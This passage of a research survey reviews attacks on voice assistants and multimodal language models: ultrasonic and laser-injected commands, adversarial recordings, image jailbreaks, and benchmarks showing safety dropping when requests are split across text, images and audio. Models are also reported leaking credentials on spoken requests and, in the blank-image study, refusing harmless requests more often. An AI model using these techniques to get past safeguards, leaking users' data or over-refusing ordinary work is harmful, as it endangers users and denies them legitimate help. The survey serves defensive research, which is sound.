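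Fang and colleagues also tested Carlini and Wagner's method on the four online services, and it scored 0 out of 10 on each, so the 2020 measurement has held up. Abdullah and colleagues thought that the difficulty of transferring attacks came from "some inherent property" of speech recognisers, but it came at least partly from the attack methods of the time. The failure to transfer was temporary, as it was for the LiDAR attack that at first fooled only one detector, and lasted about four years. Fang and colleagues also noticed that more accurate recognisers seemed easier to attack, perhaps because they pick up fainter traces of speech.

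Research from 2026 confirms an exception that the 2020 review had suspected. CommanderSong's recordings had transferred from Kaldi to a commercial product, iFlytek, and Abdullah and colleagues guessed that the product was a fine-tuned version of Kaldi (one its developer had trained further for its own use). In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by fine-tuning four large public recognisers in three languages, then altering recordings using only the original public models. The altered recordings raised the fine-tuned versions' average word error rate (mistakes relative to the number of words spoken) from 16.4% to 92.6%.

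These alterations only garble the transcript, which is much easier than producing a chosen phrase. They could ruin a transcription service but couldn't make a voice assistant open a door. Still, many organisations build on public models and keep their own versions secret, which seems to protect them very little against this kind of disruption.

### Why the attackers needed no jailbreak

The assistants in these experiments had no training to refuse harmful requests, and the test commands were things owners ask for every day, such as opening a garage door. The commands were harmful because an attacker gave them. The missing safeguard was authentication, a check that a command comes from someone entitled to give it.

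Smart speakers accepted commands from any voice by default. In effect, their makers relied on walls and locked doors to keep strangers out of earshot, but an attacker can send commands through a window with a laser. Sugawara and colleagues found that even with voice recognition switched on, Google and Amazon speakers treated an unfamiliar voice as a guest. Guests couldn't buy anything, presumably because the speaker had no way to identify which account to charge, but they could unlock a door.

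Phones were stricter, but they checked only that the wake word was in the owner's voice. The rest of the command could come from anyone. The check was also weak. On all four phones and tablets in the laser study, a stock synthetic voice was close enough to the owner's to pass. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues set up an iPhone with one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could wake it.

Some sensitive actions required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before requiring the user to switch to a phone app. Google let device makers set their own limits, and the maker of a popular smart lock set none. Ford's cars also allowed unlimited guesses, although an intruder who got in still couldn't drive away. An unofficial service that connected Tesla cars to Google's assistant required no PIN. These findings date from 2019 and 2020, and the researchers told the companies before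 publishing, so the products may have changed.

These attacks resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaking, because an outsider gave the instructions and the voice assistant carried them out with its owner's authority.

### What the defences stopped

Better microphones would block inaudible commands in the hardware. Zhang and colleagues could wake the iPhone 6 Plus with ultrasound only from 2 centimetres away, and it accepted none of the ultrasonic commands they tried after that. They recommended its microphone as a model for others. But two later phones in the same test, the 6s and the 7 Plus, did accept commands, so Apple may not have made the 6 Plus resistant on purpose.

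Covering a microphone's chip with opaque resin, as some manufacturers already do, may not be enough to protect the microphone from light. When Sugawara and colleagues tried this on a test microphone, light no longer affected the chip, but the thin membrane beside it still responded. They suggest a barrier that blocks light but lets sound bend around it, based on designs that engineers had proposed for other purposes.

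Software can also look for traces that an attack leaves in the recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ultrasonic commands from normal speech, and it was right on all 14 test samples. Only seven of these were attacks, and a detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Every sample was also the same two-word phrase, so the test shows that detection is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it would be. Software could also compare the signals from a device's microphones, since sound reaches all of them and a narrow laser beam reaches only one.

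*Liveness detection* tries to tell whether speech came from a person or a loudspeaker. This should help against any attack played aloud, including the altered songs. When Abdullah and colleagues reviewed these methods, one worked only within 6 centimetres, and others had no stated range. Several also relied on machine learning, which an attacker who knows about the defence can try to fool. Abdullah and colleagues considered a method by Blue and colleagues (2018) more promising because it was effective at 5 metres and withstood attackers who knew how it worked. Sugawara and colleagues expected liveness checks to stop laser commands too, but left adding them to products for future work.

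Speaker verification, which checks who is speaking, addresses the missing authentication more directly, but altered recordings can fool it as well. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a collection of 628,000 recordings altered to pass as a particular speaker. Even after playback through the air, their improved attack succeeded at least 33.5% of the time. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 11.2%, meaning that it can be set to miss 11.2% of attacks while rejecting 11.2% of genuine speech. At that setting, a household that gives twenty commands a day would have about two rejected, which most people wouldn't put up with.

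Developers can also train the recogniser on altered recordings. Abdullah and colleagues doubted that this would work for speech, partly because it can make the system worse at understanding ordinary users. Nafez and colleagues report better results with a version of this training that concentrates on alterations made on the public model. It cut the error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, still well above the 16.4% for unaltered speech.

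Asking for confirmation can block an attack even when the assistant doesn't recognise it. A PIN works against ultrasound, lasers and altered songs, provided that the attacker can't overhear it or keep guessing. Sugawara and colleagues also suggest that the assistant ask a simple random question before it acts, which would stop an attacker who is too far away to hear the question. Both checks make voice control less convenient, since people use it to avoid extra steps.

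By 2020, products mostly used this simpler kind of defence: PINs, a requirement to unlock the phone before certain commands, and a voice check on the wake word.

### What carries over to a model that can refuse

An attack on the older voice assistants succeeded once the right words reached the text stage. With an aligned model, delivering a harmful request perfectly by ultrasound or any other means achieves no more than typing it, and the model may still refuse. The microphone attacks are therefore poor evidence that sound makes jailbreaks easier.

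Attacks on voice assistants are better evidence about the risk from outsiders. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down requests with harmful content, but "open the garage door" is harmless when the owner says it. A model connected to locks, cars or payment accounts needs a way to identify the speaker, even if it reliably refuses to explain dangerous chemistry. Without one, it could carry out a stranger's voice command, as a smart speaker did in 2019.

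The attacks on speech recognition resemble adversarial jailbreaks more closely, because both search for an input that pushes a neural network towards a chosen result. But an altered recording could change only the recogniser's transcript, and the experiments did not test what an attacker could do to a language model that takes in sound directly.

The early attacks' failure to transfer between models is also less reassuring for jailbreaks. An attack on a recogniser had to produce one exact sentence, and a single wrong word could ruin it. A jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers, so an alteration that loses some precision on a new model might still work. Speaker verification addresses the assistants' main weakness, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak by the account's owner.

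## How much control does each input channel give an attacker?

The experiments on speech recognisers did not settle what an attacker could do to a language model that takes in sound or pictures directly. Many researchers expect attacks on these models to be easy, because a picture or a recording gives the attacker many numbers to set. Counting bits is one way to examine that argument. A bit has two possible values, so an input of n bits can take 2ⁿ different forms.

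### Raw capacity

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Even a small picture or a short recording carries far more.

| Input | Calculation | Bits | Tokens with the same capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text token | log₂ 50,000 | 15.6 | 1 |
| One second of sound (16 kHz, 16-bit) | 16,000 × 16 | 256,000 | about 16,400 |
| One colour picture, 224 by 224 pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 | 1,204,224 | about 77,000 |

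A thumbnail-sized picture gives an attacker about as many possible inputs as a text the length of a short novel. In MiniGPT-4, an early open model that accepts images, such a picture takes up only 32 positions in the sequence. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. The number of ways to fill 32 positions with words from a 10,000-word dictionary has 129 digits.

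But users can enter more than 32 tokens. Many current models accept a pasted document of 77,000 tokens, which has as much raw capacity as the picture. The picture holds that capacity in far fewer positions, and its values can change in tiny steps, which matters more.

These figures are upper limits, because a model discards much of what it receives. In Gemma-4 12B, a colour patch of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 values, which the first linear transformation reduces to 3,840 numbers. An attacker could therefore alter the patch in at least 3,072 independent ways that leave those numbers unchanged. Sound may lose less at this stage, because a 40-millisecond window at 16 kHz has only 640 samples, few enough to fit in 3,840 numbers without loss.

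Information that survives the first step may still not affect the answer. Two photographs of the same cat, taken a second apart, differ in nearly every pixel, but a model will describe both as a cat. An attacker has to find the rare inputs that have the desired effect, and the number of possible inputs doesn't show how hard that is. The ceilings also assume that the attacker can set every value exactly. That is possible with an uploaded file, but sounds played through the air and printed images lose fine detail.

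### Signal and meaning

People use very little of a sound channel's capacity when they talk. Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in all of them, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from the French national research centre, CNRS. Each syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, measured by how hard it is to guess. Speakers of languages whose syllables carry more information say fewer of them per second, so the rates are nearly the same.

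*Speech Technology Progress Based on New Machine Learning Paradigm* (2019) gives a rougher estimate of 50 to 60 bits a second. This assigns 5 or 6 bits to each speech sound, as if all sounds were equally likely. Including volume, pace and intonation raises the estimate to several hundred bits a second. Even at 500 bits a second, speech would be only 0.2% of the recording's 256,000 bits a second.

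An attacker can use either part of the channel. A spoken request uses the 39 bits, equivalent to two or three text tokens a second, so speech delivers a message more slowly than pasted text. The other 99.8% is useful only for pushing the network towards a result through details that mean nothing to a listener.

A cascaded system takes most of that second option away, although attackers can still fool its transcriber, as Fang and colleagues did.

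### Why more inputs can make a network easier to fool

The theoretical case for worrying about large inputs rests on many small changes adding up. Suppose a network is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds the results. Before training, developers set the weights at random, and they make them smaller when there are more inputs, with a typical size of 1/√d, to keep the total in a sensible range. Now an attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, and chooses the direction of each change so that all of them push the total the same way. The combined effect is about

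d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and leave an effect of about ε, however many inputs there were. The attacker's effect is therefore √d times as large as that of random noise. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proved that the same growth holds for a wide range of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d itself, but overlooked that weights shrink as inputs are added.

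The proof applies to networks before training, when the weights are random and independent. It assumes a standard way of setting these initial weights and a common neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero for about half of its inputs. It doesn't cover residual connections, which let signals skip layers and which modern language models use throughout.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested whether the pattern holds after training. They copied pixels to enlarge 32-by-32-pixel photographs to as much as 256 by 256, then trained separate networks for each size. Vulnerability still grew with √d. The larger pictures contained no new information, and the networks classified them no more accurately. The attacker just had more values to set, because they could change each copy of a pixel separately.

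Training on adversarial examples weakened this effect and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then. In another test, which used photographs that were high-resolution to begin with, networks trained this way balanced accuracy and resistance to attack better on the full-size pictures than on shrunken ones. Shrinking every picture is therefore not an ideal defence, even if it leaves the attacker fewer values to change.

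### Tests across image sizes

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge a picture. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) shrank high-resolution pictures instead. They used three collections: 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, 30 kinds of food, and AI-generated images that a network had to trace to one of 10 generators. Each collection came in four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each collection and size, they used four network designs, each in one undefended version and three versions with different defences, which made 192 networks.

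The researchers took the most resistant network at each size and measured how much they had to alter the pictures to fool it on 90% of those it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the alteration needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the AI-generated images.

Those factors refer to the mean *squared* change, so the typical change per pixel fell by about 2.4, 3.9 and 4.7 times. A 400-pixel picture has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, so the √d rule would predict a fall of 6.25 times, all else being equal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that training on adversarial examples weakens the effect, and most of these networks were trained that way, so a smaller fall is not surprising. Among undefended networks on the food and AI-generated images, the fall ranged from about 2.6 to 11 times. The direction of the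 trend is much better established than any exact formula for it.

For one of the four designs, a larger number of network inputs can't explain the trend. That design used CLIP, an OpenAI image encoder that many multimodal models use, and resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it. The network therefore had the same number of inputs at every picture size, yet smaller changes still fooled it when the pictures were larger.

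The study also undermines an influential 2019 theory by Shafahi and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, because nearly every point lies close to the edge of its region. Their proof requires each class of pictures to be spread fairly evenly through the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of that space each class occupies and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as pictures get larger. With realistic numbers, the minimum probability of an adversarial example that the theory guarantees is below zero, so the theory makes no prediction about them.

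Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already argued that images don't meet such assumptions and that the classifiers are at fault. The 2026 study leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the images or the networks.

They also tested how much larger a change is needed to force a *particular* wrong answer, which is closer to what "control" usually means. At the smallest size, forcing a chosen label took on average 3.5 to 3.8 times as much squared change as causing any error. At the largest size, this ratio fell to about 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food but rose slightly, to 3.9, for AI-generated images. These ratios are too small to protect anyone from targeted attacks.

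*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers another explanation of why large inputs are hard to defend. The researchers estimated in how many independent directions the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one concept, such as "cat", extends. For CLIP, the set extended in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. Replacing the concept with a meaningless string of letters gave much the same result. If the set of inputs that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture should be close to one of them.

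The search for confident examples started from random noise, so some of their spread reflects the starting points. Still, every starting point led to an image that the network confidently labelled "cat", and no person would see a cat in any of them. Across 18 networks, those whose sets of confident examples extended in fewer directions were more resistant to attack, as the explanation predicts. Even in the most resistant networks, the number of directions remained far from the figure for natural images.

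All these experiments measured wrong labels, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

### Control measured in tokens

An early attempt to measure control over a language model's output came from Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Fort bypassed the text input and altered the vectors that a model calculates from it, trying to make the model continue with an exact string of randomly chosen tokens. The measure of control, κ, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling one input vector, with success in half of attempts. Fort related it to the size of the vector:

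κ = (d × p) / (χ × log₂ V)

Here d is the number of values in the vector, p is the number of bits in each value, and V is the vocabulary size. The "attack resistance", χ, is the number of input bits the attacker must control to determine one bit of output.

For a small model with d = 512 and p = 16, one vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. (Fort's paper gives the number of possible vectors as 2²⁰⁴⁸, but it should be 2⁸¹⁹².) If V is 50,000 and χ is 21, each output token requires 21 × 15.6 ≈ 328 bits of input, so the attacker can dictate about 8,192 / 328 ≈ 25 tokens.

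Fort measured 24 for this model, but the agreement proves little because χ came from the same measurement. The relation is useful only if χ is roughly constant across models. The table uses χ = 21 to predict κ for all eight models Fort tested.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Predicted κ | Measured κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 25 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 37 | 36 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 37 | 27 |
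| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 50 | 70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 100 | 128 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 100 | 78 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 100 | 43 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 125 | 105 |

The predictions are within about 40% for every model except Phi-1. That is good accuracy for such a simple formula. However, the results for Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1 differ threefold even though their vectors are the same size, so something besides capacity must affect the results.

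Fort also tried to control Pythia-70M by replacing ordinary text tokens. It took about 8 input tokens to control one output token, so a vector gave roughly 200 times as much control as a token. Per bit, however, text was more efficient, needing about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 22 for vectors. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The vectors' advantage came entirely from their greater capacity, and Fort concluded that converting input to tokens is a strong defence.

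The altered vector also kept its full control over the output when 100 other tokens separated the two. With 2,000 tokens between them, one vector could still determine about 8 output tokens.

Fort argued that multimodal models expose this weakness because they insert pictures as vectors among the text, but this overstates what an attacker with a picture can do. The attacker chooses the picture v, which the encoder E and connector P turn into the vectors P(E(v)) that the language model receives. Many vectors may correspond to no picture. The experiments also placed no limit on the size of the alterations. None of the eight models accepted images or had been trained to refuse requests, and the largest had 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Fort's figures are best read as a historical upper bound on control over small models.

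A jailbreak also requires much less control than dictating 25 exact tokens. If an attacker had to force only the first ten tokens of a reply, and the model then continued in the same way, the attack would take about 83 input tokens by Fort's figure for text, or one paragraph. A text prompt can easily hold that many, so if text attacks fail, it is likely because attackers can't find the right tokens.

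### The image jailbreaks of 2023

Pictures have their clearest advantage over text when an attacker is searching for the right input. With full access to a model, an attacker can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the answer, then adjust the whole picture in small steps. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared the two channels on open models. It first tested two existing automated text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens. The better one made GPT-2, a model without safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in up to 84% of attempts, but it succeeded in at most 8% against Vicuna, an aligned model.

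The 8% result for Vicuna is weak evidence that the model is aligned, because the automated attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist in a test on GPT-2. The researchers used brute force to find short inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token, so that every test case had a solution, and then gave the attacks the same task. The better attack solved 11% of the cases, and only 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens.

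Carlini and colleagues' altered pictures succeeded in every attempt on all three open multimodal models they tested. Two of these, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, were built on Vicuna, the language model that had resisted the text attacks. The test was lenient, since a reply counted as a success if it contained the toxic phrase anywhere. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would work too, because the success of the picture attacks showed that the models could produce harmful replies.

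Qi and colleagues designed a picture using a small set of hateful sentences, but the picture also made MiniGPT-4 more likely to comply with requests on unrelated subjects. People judged ten replies to each of 40 harmful requests. The table shows how often the model complied when the request came with an ordinary picture, a picture the researchers could alter without limit, or a 32-token text they designed for the same purpose.

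| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Altered picture | Designed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The text took about 12 times as much computation as the picture and did worse in every category. For violence and crime, the model complied less often with the text than with no attack.

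MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it complied with half of the requests about violence and crime even without an attack. A version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2 is a better test because it had much more safety training. In a separate experiment with prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, an altered picture raised the LLaVA model's share of toxic replies from 9.2% to 52.3%. Stronger text-based alignment lowered the starting rate but didn't stop the attack.

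Qi and colleagues called visual input a "weak link" because it is continuous and has many dimensions. But they noted that no theory guaranteed a difference between visual input and text, and that better text methods might narrow it.

Zou and colleagues (2023) soon published automatically designed texts that jailbroke a broad range of language models, as Qi and colleagues noted in a later version of their paper. This bore out Carlini and colleagues' conjecture. Pictures had worked much better than text partly because the text attacks were poor, much as altered recordings had failed to transfer because of the limits of the 2020 audio attacks.

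The comparisons also left out text jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, which made up most jailbreaks at the time and required no computation. Beating an automated text attack therefore doesn't show that images made the easiest attack any easier.

The other half of the argument has held up better. The 2026 experiments show that CLIP is still easy to fool, and both MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA used versions of it to process images.

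Developers can reduce the capacity a picture gives an attacker without shrinking the picture. Qi and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to a picture and then restores it with an image generator, a process that tends to replace the attacker's fine detail with ordinary detail. For pictures altered without limit, the defence cut MiniGPT-4's share of toxic replies from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary picture. It was less reliable against the faintest alterations, where some settings left the share near 50%. The attackers had not designed their pictures to survive the defence, and Qi and colleagues warned that attackers who did so might succeed.

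### With and without access to the model

For an attacker with full access to a model, an input channel's capacity is a reasonable guide to how easy the channel is to attack. Large, continuous inputs make an automated search for attacks easier in image classifiers, Fort's small language models and the multimodal models of 2023. Anyone can have full access to an open model, but they can usually also retrain it to remove its refusals, so altering a picture may not be their easiest attack.

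Users of a closed model see only its replies. If a reply reveals only whether the model refused, the attacker learns at most one bit from it, even if the picture they sent contained 1.2 million bits. Testing each of the picture's values separately would take 150,528 attempts, and the provider might notice long before the attacker finished. The picture's extra capacity helps an attacker with full access to the model, but for other attackers it mostly makes the search larger.

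Such an attacker can design the picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Qi and colleagues had some success between open models. A picture designed for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from the LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9%, far short of the 52.3% from a picture designed for LLaVA itself. Later attempts to transfer image jailbreaks mostly failed. These results couldn't be predicted by counting the bits in the picture, and the same is true of sound. Five seconds of audio has more raw capacity than the picture, but the altered recordings of 2020 didn't work even on a second copy of the same recogniser.

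The LiDAR attacks suggest that an attacker with enough capacity can succeed without access to the model. Attackers who could place only 60 false points had to know how the detector worked internally, but those who could place thousands did not. The equivalent for a multimodal model is a picture that shows or spells out what the attacker wants. It uses a tiny part of the channel and requires no access to the model, but the model can read the request and refuse it.

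## Does measured safety fall as modalities are added?

The image jailbreaks of 2023 depended on pictures that researchers had designed for particular models. A simpler test is to make the same harmful request in text, pictures, speech and video, and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. *Omni-SafetyBench* runs this test on 11 omni-modal models, which accept all four kinds of input, and concludes that safety falls sharply as inputs become more complex. The measured safety does fall, but the tests differ in more than the number of modalities.

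### One request in 24 forms

The study used 972 harmful requests from five existing test sets, in eight categories such as fraud, hate speech and physical harm. Each request appears in 24 forms, which makes 23,328 tests. Four forms use text, image, video or audio alone. Eight pair typed text with one other input, and twelve combine typed text with audio and either an image or a video.

To build the combined forms, the team extracted the phrase that makes each request harmful. They turned it into a generated image or video, a picture of the words, or a recording of a synthetic voice reading it, sometimes over noise. The typed text referred to that attachment. In the detective-novel example, the user would attach a picture of the words "who the murderer is" and type "explain what the image asks about".

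A model that can't make out a noisy recording may give a harmless answer by accident. So the researchers also asked each model a harmless question about what the input contained, and counted its answer to the harmful request only if it had described the input correctly. Five language models decided by majority vote whether the tested model had understood the input, given a harmful answer or refused. The vote matched human labels for harmfulness on 89.6% of a set of 500 answers.

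Let A be the share of understood requests that drew a harmful answer and R the share that the model refused. The safety score is

S = (1 − A) × (1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

VITA-1.5, an open model, gave harmful answers to 36.57% of audio-visual requests and refused 46.83%, so its score is

0.6343 × 1.2342 / 1.5 ≈ 0.52

A model that refuses everything scores 1, while one that never refuses but always answers harmlessly scores only 0.67. The score therefore penalises the safe, partial answers that OpenAI's newer training encourages. The share of harmful answers is easier to interpret, and the table gives it in brackets.

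| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Audio-visual with text | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.84 (7%) | 0.77 (9%) | 0.76 (11%) | 0.82 |
| gemini-3-pro | 0.89 (7%) | 0.78 (20%) | 0.75 (28%) | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.80 (11%) | 0.67 (21%) | 0.63 (24%) | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 (5%) | 0.60 (37%) | 0.52 (37%) | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 (18%) | 0.43 (47%) | 0.32 (60%) | 0.45 |
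| Unified-IO2 | 0.34 (60%) | 0.30 (58%) | 0.28 (65%) | 0.83 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.75 (16%) | 0.59 (31%) | 0.53 (37%) | 0.65 |

The average safety score falls by 0.16 points from one modality to two, and by another 0.06 from two to three. Some of the published scores differ from what the formula gives, by as much as 0.11 for gemini-3-pro. Recalculating all the scores from the published rates gives averages of 0.75, 0.57 and 0.53 for one, two and three modalities, so the average still falls with each added modality.

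The drop in safety varies widely between models. Gemini-2.5-pro and MiniCPM-o 2.6 start only 0.10 apart, but Gemini loses 0.08 in total while MiniCPM-o loses 0.42. VITA-1.5 ties for the best score on single modalities but falls to the middle of the group when modalities are combined, which a developer testing one input at a time would not have seen.

### Consistent and unsafe

The last column of the table measures how much a model's safety varies between forms. If σ is the standard deviation of its 24 safety scores, then

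consistency = e^(−5σ)

A model with the same score on every form has σ = 0 and a consistency of 1, whether that score is 0.9 or 0.1. Unified-IO2's consistency of 0.83 means that its scores typically lie within about 0.04 of their average, which is only 0.30. Its consistency is high because it is unsafe in every form. VITA-1.5's average safety score is twice as high, but its scores vary by about 0.17.

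Consistency therefore indicates how much a user could gain by switching modality. A user of Unified-IO2 gains little because the model already gives harmful answers to 60% of simple requests.

An attacker can choose the form of a request, so a model's lowest score matters more than its average. The lowest score is 0.71 for gemini-2.5-pro, 0.60 for gemini-3-pro and 0.19 for MiniCPM-o 2.6. Even this score may understate the risk, because an attacker who tries all 24 forms of the same request needs only one to work.

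Seven of the 11 models were weakest on a form that combined text, sound and vision, but half of the 24 forms combine all three. If every form were equally likely to be a model's weakest, seven or more of the 11 models would be weakest on such a form about 27% of the time. Of the other four models, Gemini-2.5-pro was weakest on noisy speech with typed text, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 on a picture with typed text.

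### Number or form?

More detailed results for MiniCPM-o 2.6 help to separate the number of inputs from the form of the request.

| Form of the request | Harmful answers | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text only | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Speech with typed text | 49.8% | 0.40 |
| Words in a picture, with typed text | 62.3% | 0.29 |
| Words in a picture, speech and typed text | 61.3% | 0.28 |

Adding speech, the third modality, to the picture made almost no difference to MiniCPM-o 2.6's safety here. Typed text scored 0.75 and the four single-modality forms averaged 0.74, so the image, video and audio forms must have averaged about 0.74. The model resisted a complete request about equally well whichever single modality carried it, but its safety fell sharply when the typed text pointed to a harmful phrase in another input.

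The first added modality reduces measured safety more than the second, probably in large part because it changes the request from a complete sentence to an instruction about something in another input. Going from two inputs to three mostly repeats the harmful phrase in the new input.

The repetition also limits what the audio-visual results show about real attacks. A model given the same harmful phrase in both audio and visual form has two chances to detect it, but an attacker would more likely split the meaning so that neither part looks harmful. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests whether 15 omni-modal models and safety filters can detect harmful requests, finds that existing filters still struggle when the intent is hidden across modalities. Detection and refusal are different tasks, but this suggests that repeating the phrase makes the test easier for models than splitting the meaning would.

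Counting only the requests that a model understood has the opposite effect. Suppose a model understands 400 of 1,000 noisy recordings and gives harmful answers to 160 of those 400. That is 40% of the recordings it understood, but only 16% of all the recordings. The 40% is the better measure of the model's safety training, and the 16% is closer to what the attacker gains.

*Omni-SafetyBench* also does not test adaptive attacks. It uses no jailbreaks beyond changing the form of the requests, so its results measure how models handle plain requests.

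### Adding an input with nothing in it

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of an added modality is to keep the request unchanged and add an irrelevant input. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with a plain white image in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 17 open models, five of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about a convincing online persona for a prank.

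Using both sets of requests separates two changes that a single refusal rate would mix up. A model might get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might become more or less willing to refuse anything. To measure the second, the researchers used the threshold from signal detection theory:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means more refusals overall. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones, which gives c ≈ −0.52. With the blank picture, it refused 96.8% of harmful requests and 74.1% of harmless ones, which gives c ≈ −1.25. The picture made this model refuse much more often, and most of the increase was in refusals of harmless requests.

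Of the 22 settings, 10 became stricter, 7 became looser and 5 showed no clear change. Some of the looser models refused far fewer harmful requests. MiMo-VL-7B-RL's refusal rate on these requests fell from 93.9% to 69.6%, and that of one version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. The average across all 22 settings, however, fell only from 85.6% to 82.9%.

An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank picture. Changing the size of the picture or attaching four small ones never reversed the direction of a clear shift. In most settings, adding irrelevant text of the same length didn't reproduce the effect. Merely attaching an image can therefore make a model safer or less safe.

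Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed request and not on the image. They gave 10 open models 472 harmful requests. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the requests without a picture, 92.5% with a blank picture and 90.9% with a picture that showed something harmful.

Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, but the two groups' results differ less than that implies. On the five models that both groups tested, adding a blank picture never changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by more than 10 percentage points, and the largest change was an increase. The disagreement comes mostly from the harmless requests that sound risky and from the additional models, neither of which Li and colleagues tested.

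Silence is the audio equivalent of a blank picture. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on typed requests in five languages, paired with six seconds of silence or background noise. For four of the five open models, harmful or borderline answers were more common when any of these recordings accompanied the text, by up to 20% for Voxtral. The fifth, Qwen3-Omni, did worse with only one type of recording. The three commercial models showed no such general pattern.

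### Where the harmful part is

Li and colleagues also tested a neutral typed instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image, so that only the picture conveyed the harmful request. On average, the models refused 88% of the time when the picture contained the request as written words, but 65% when it showed a harmful scene. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 10.4% of the time when shown a harmful scene.

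Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a picture of a scene is vaguer than a written request and the researchers counted refusals, not harmful answers. But refusals fell by about 27 points when only the picture conveyed the harm, compared with about 2 points when a harmful picture was added to a harmful typed request.

Speech shows a similar difference between moving a whole request into another modality and splitting it across two. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same complete requests in typed and spoken form. Models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and Gemini-3-Pro refused more often, going from 82.5% in English text to 92.1% in clean audio. In *RedVox*, participants read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up question, and most open models responded less safely than they did to text alone. Splitting the request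 may not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because *RedVox* also includes a different kind of request, stereotypes, which often draw borderline answers.

Even when refusals carry over to speech, other safeguards may not. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, reformat or save credentials such as account numbers. Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases when the request was typed and 77.7% when it was spoken. The open models showed no such gap because they leaked most of the credentials in text too.

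### When the user tries to jailbreak the model

Adding a picture may make a plain request more likely to succeed, but it may not make the most effective attack any more effective. When Wang and colleagues used multi-turn jailbreaks, most models' refusal rates for typed requests fell below 15%. The same jailbreaks were less effective when read aloud, so an attacker with a good text jailbreak for those models gained nothing by speaking it.

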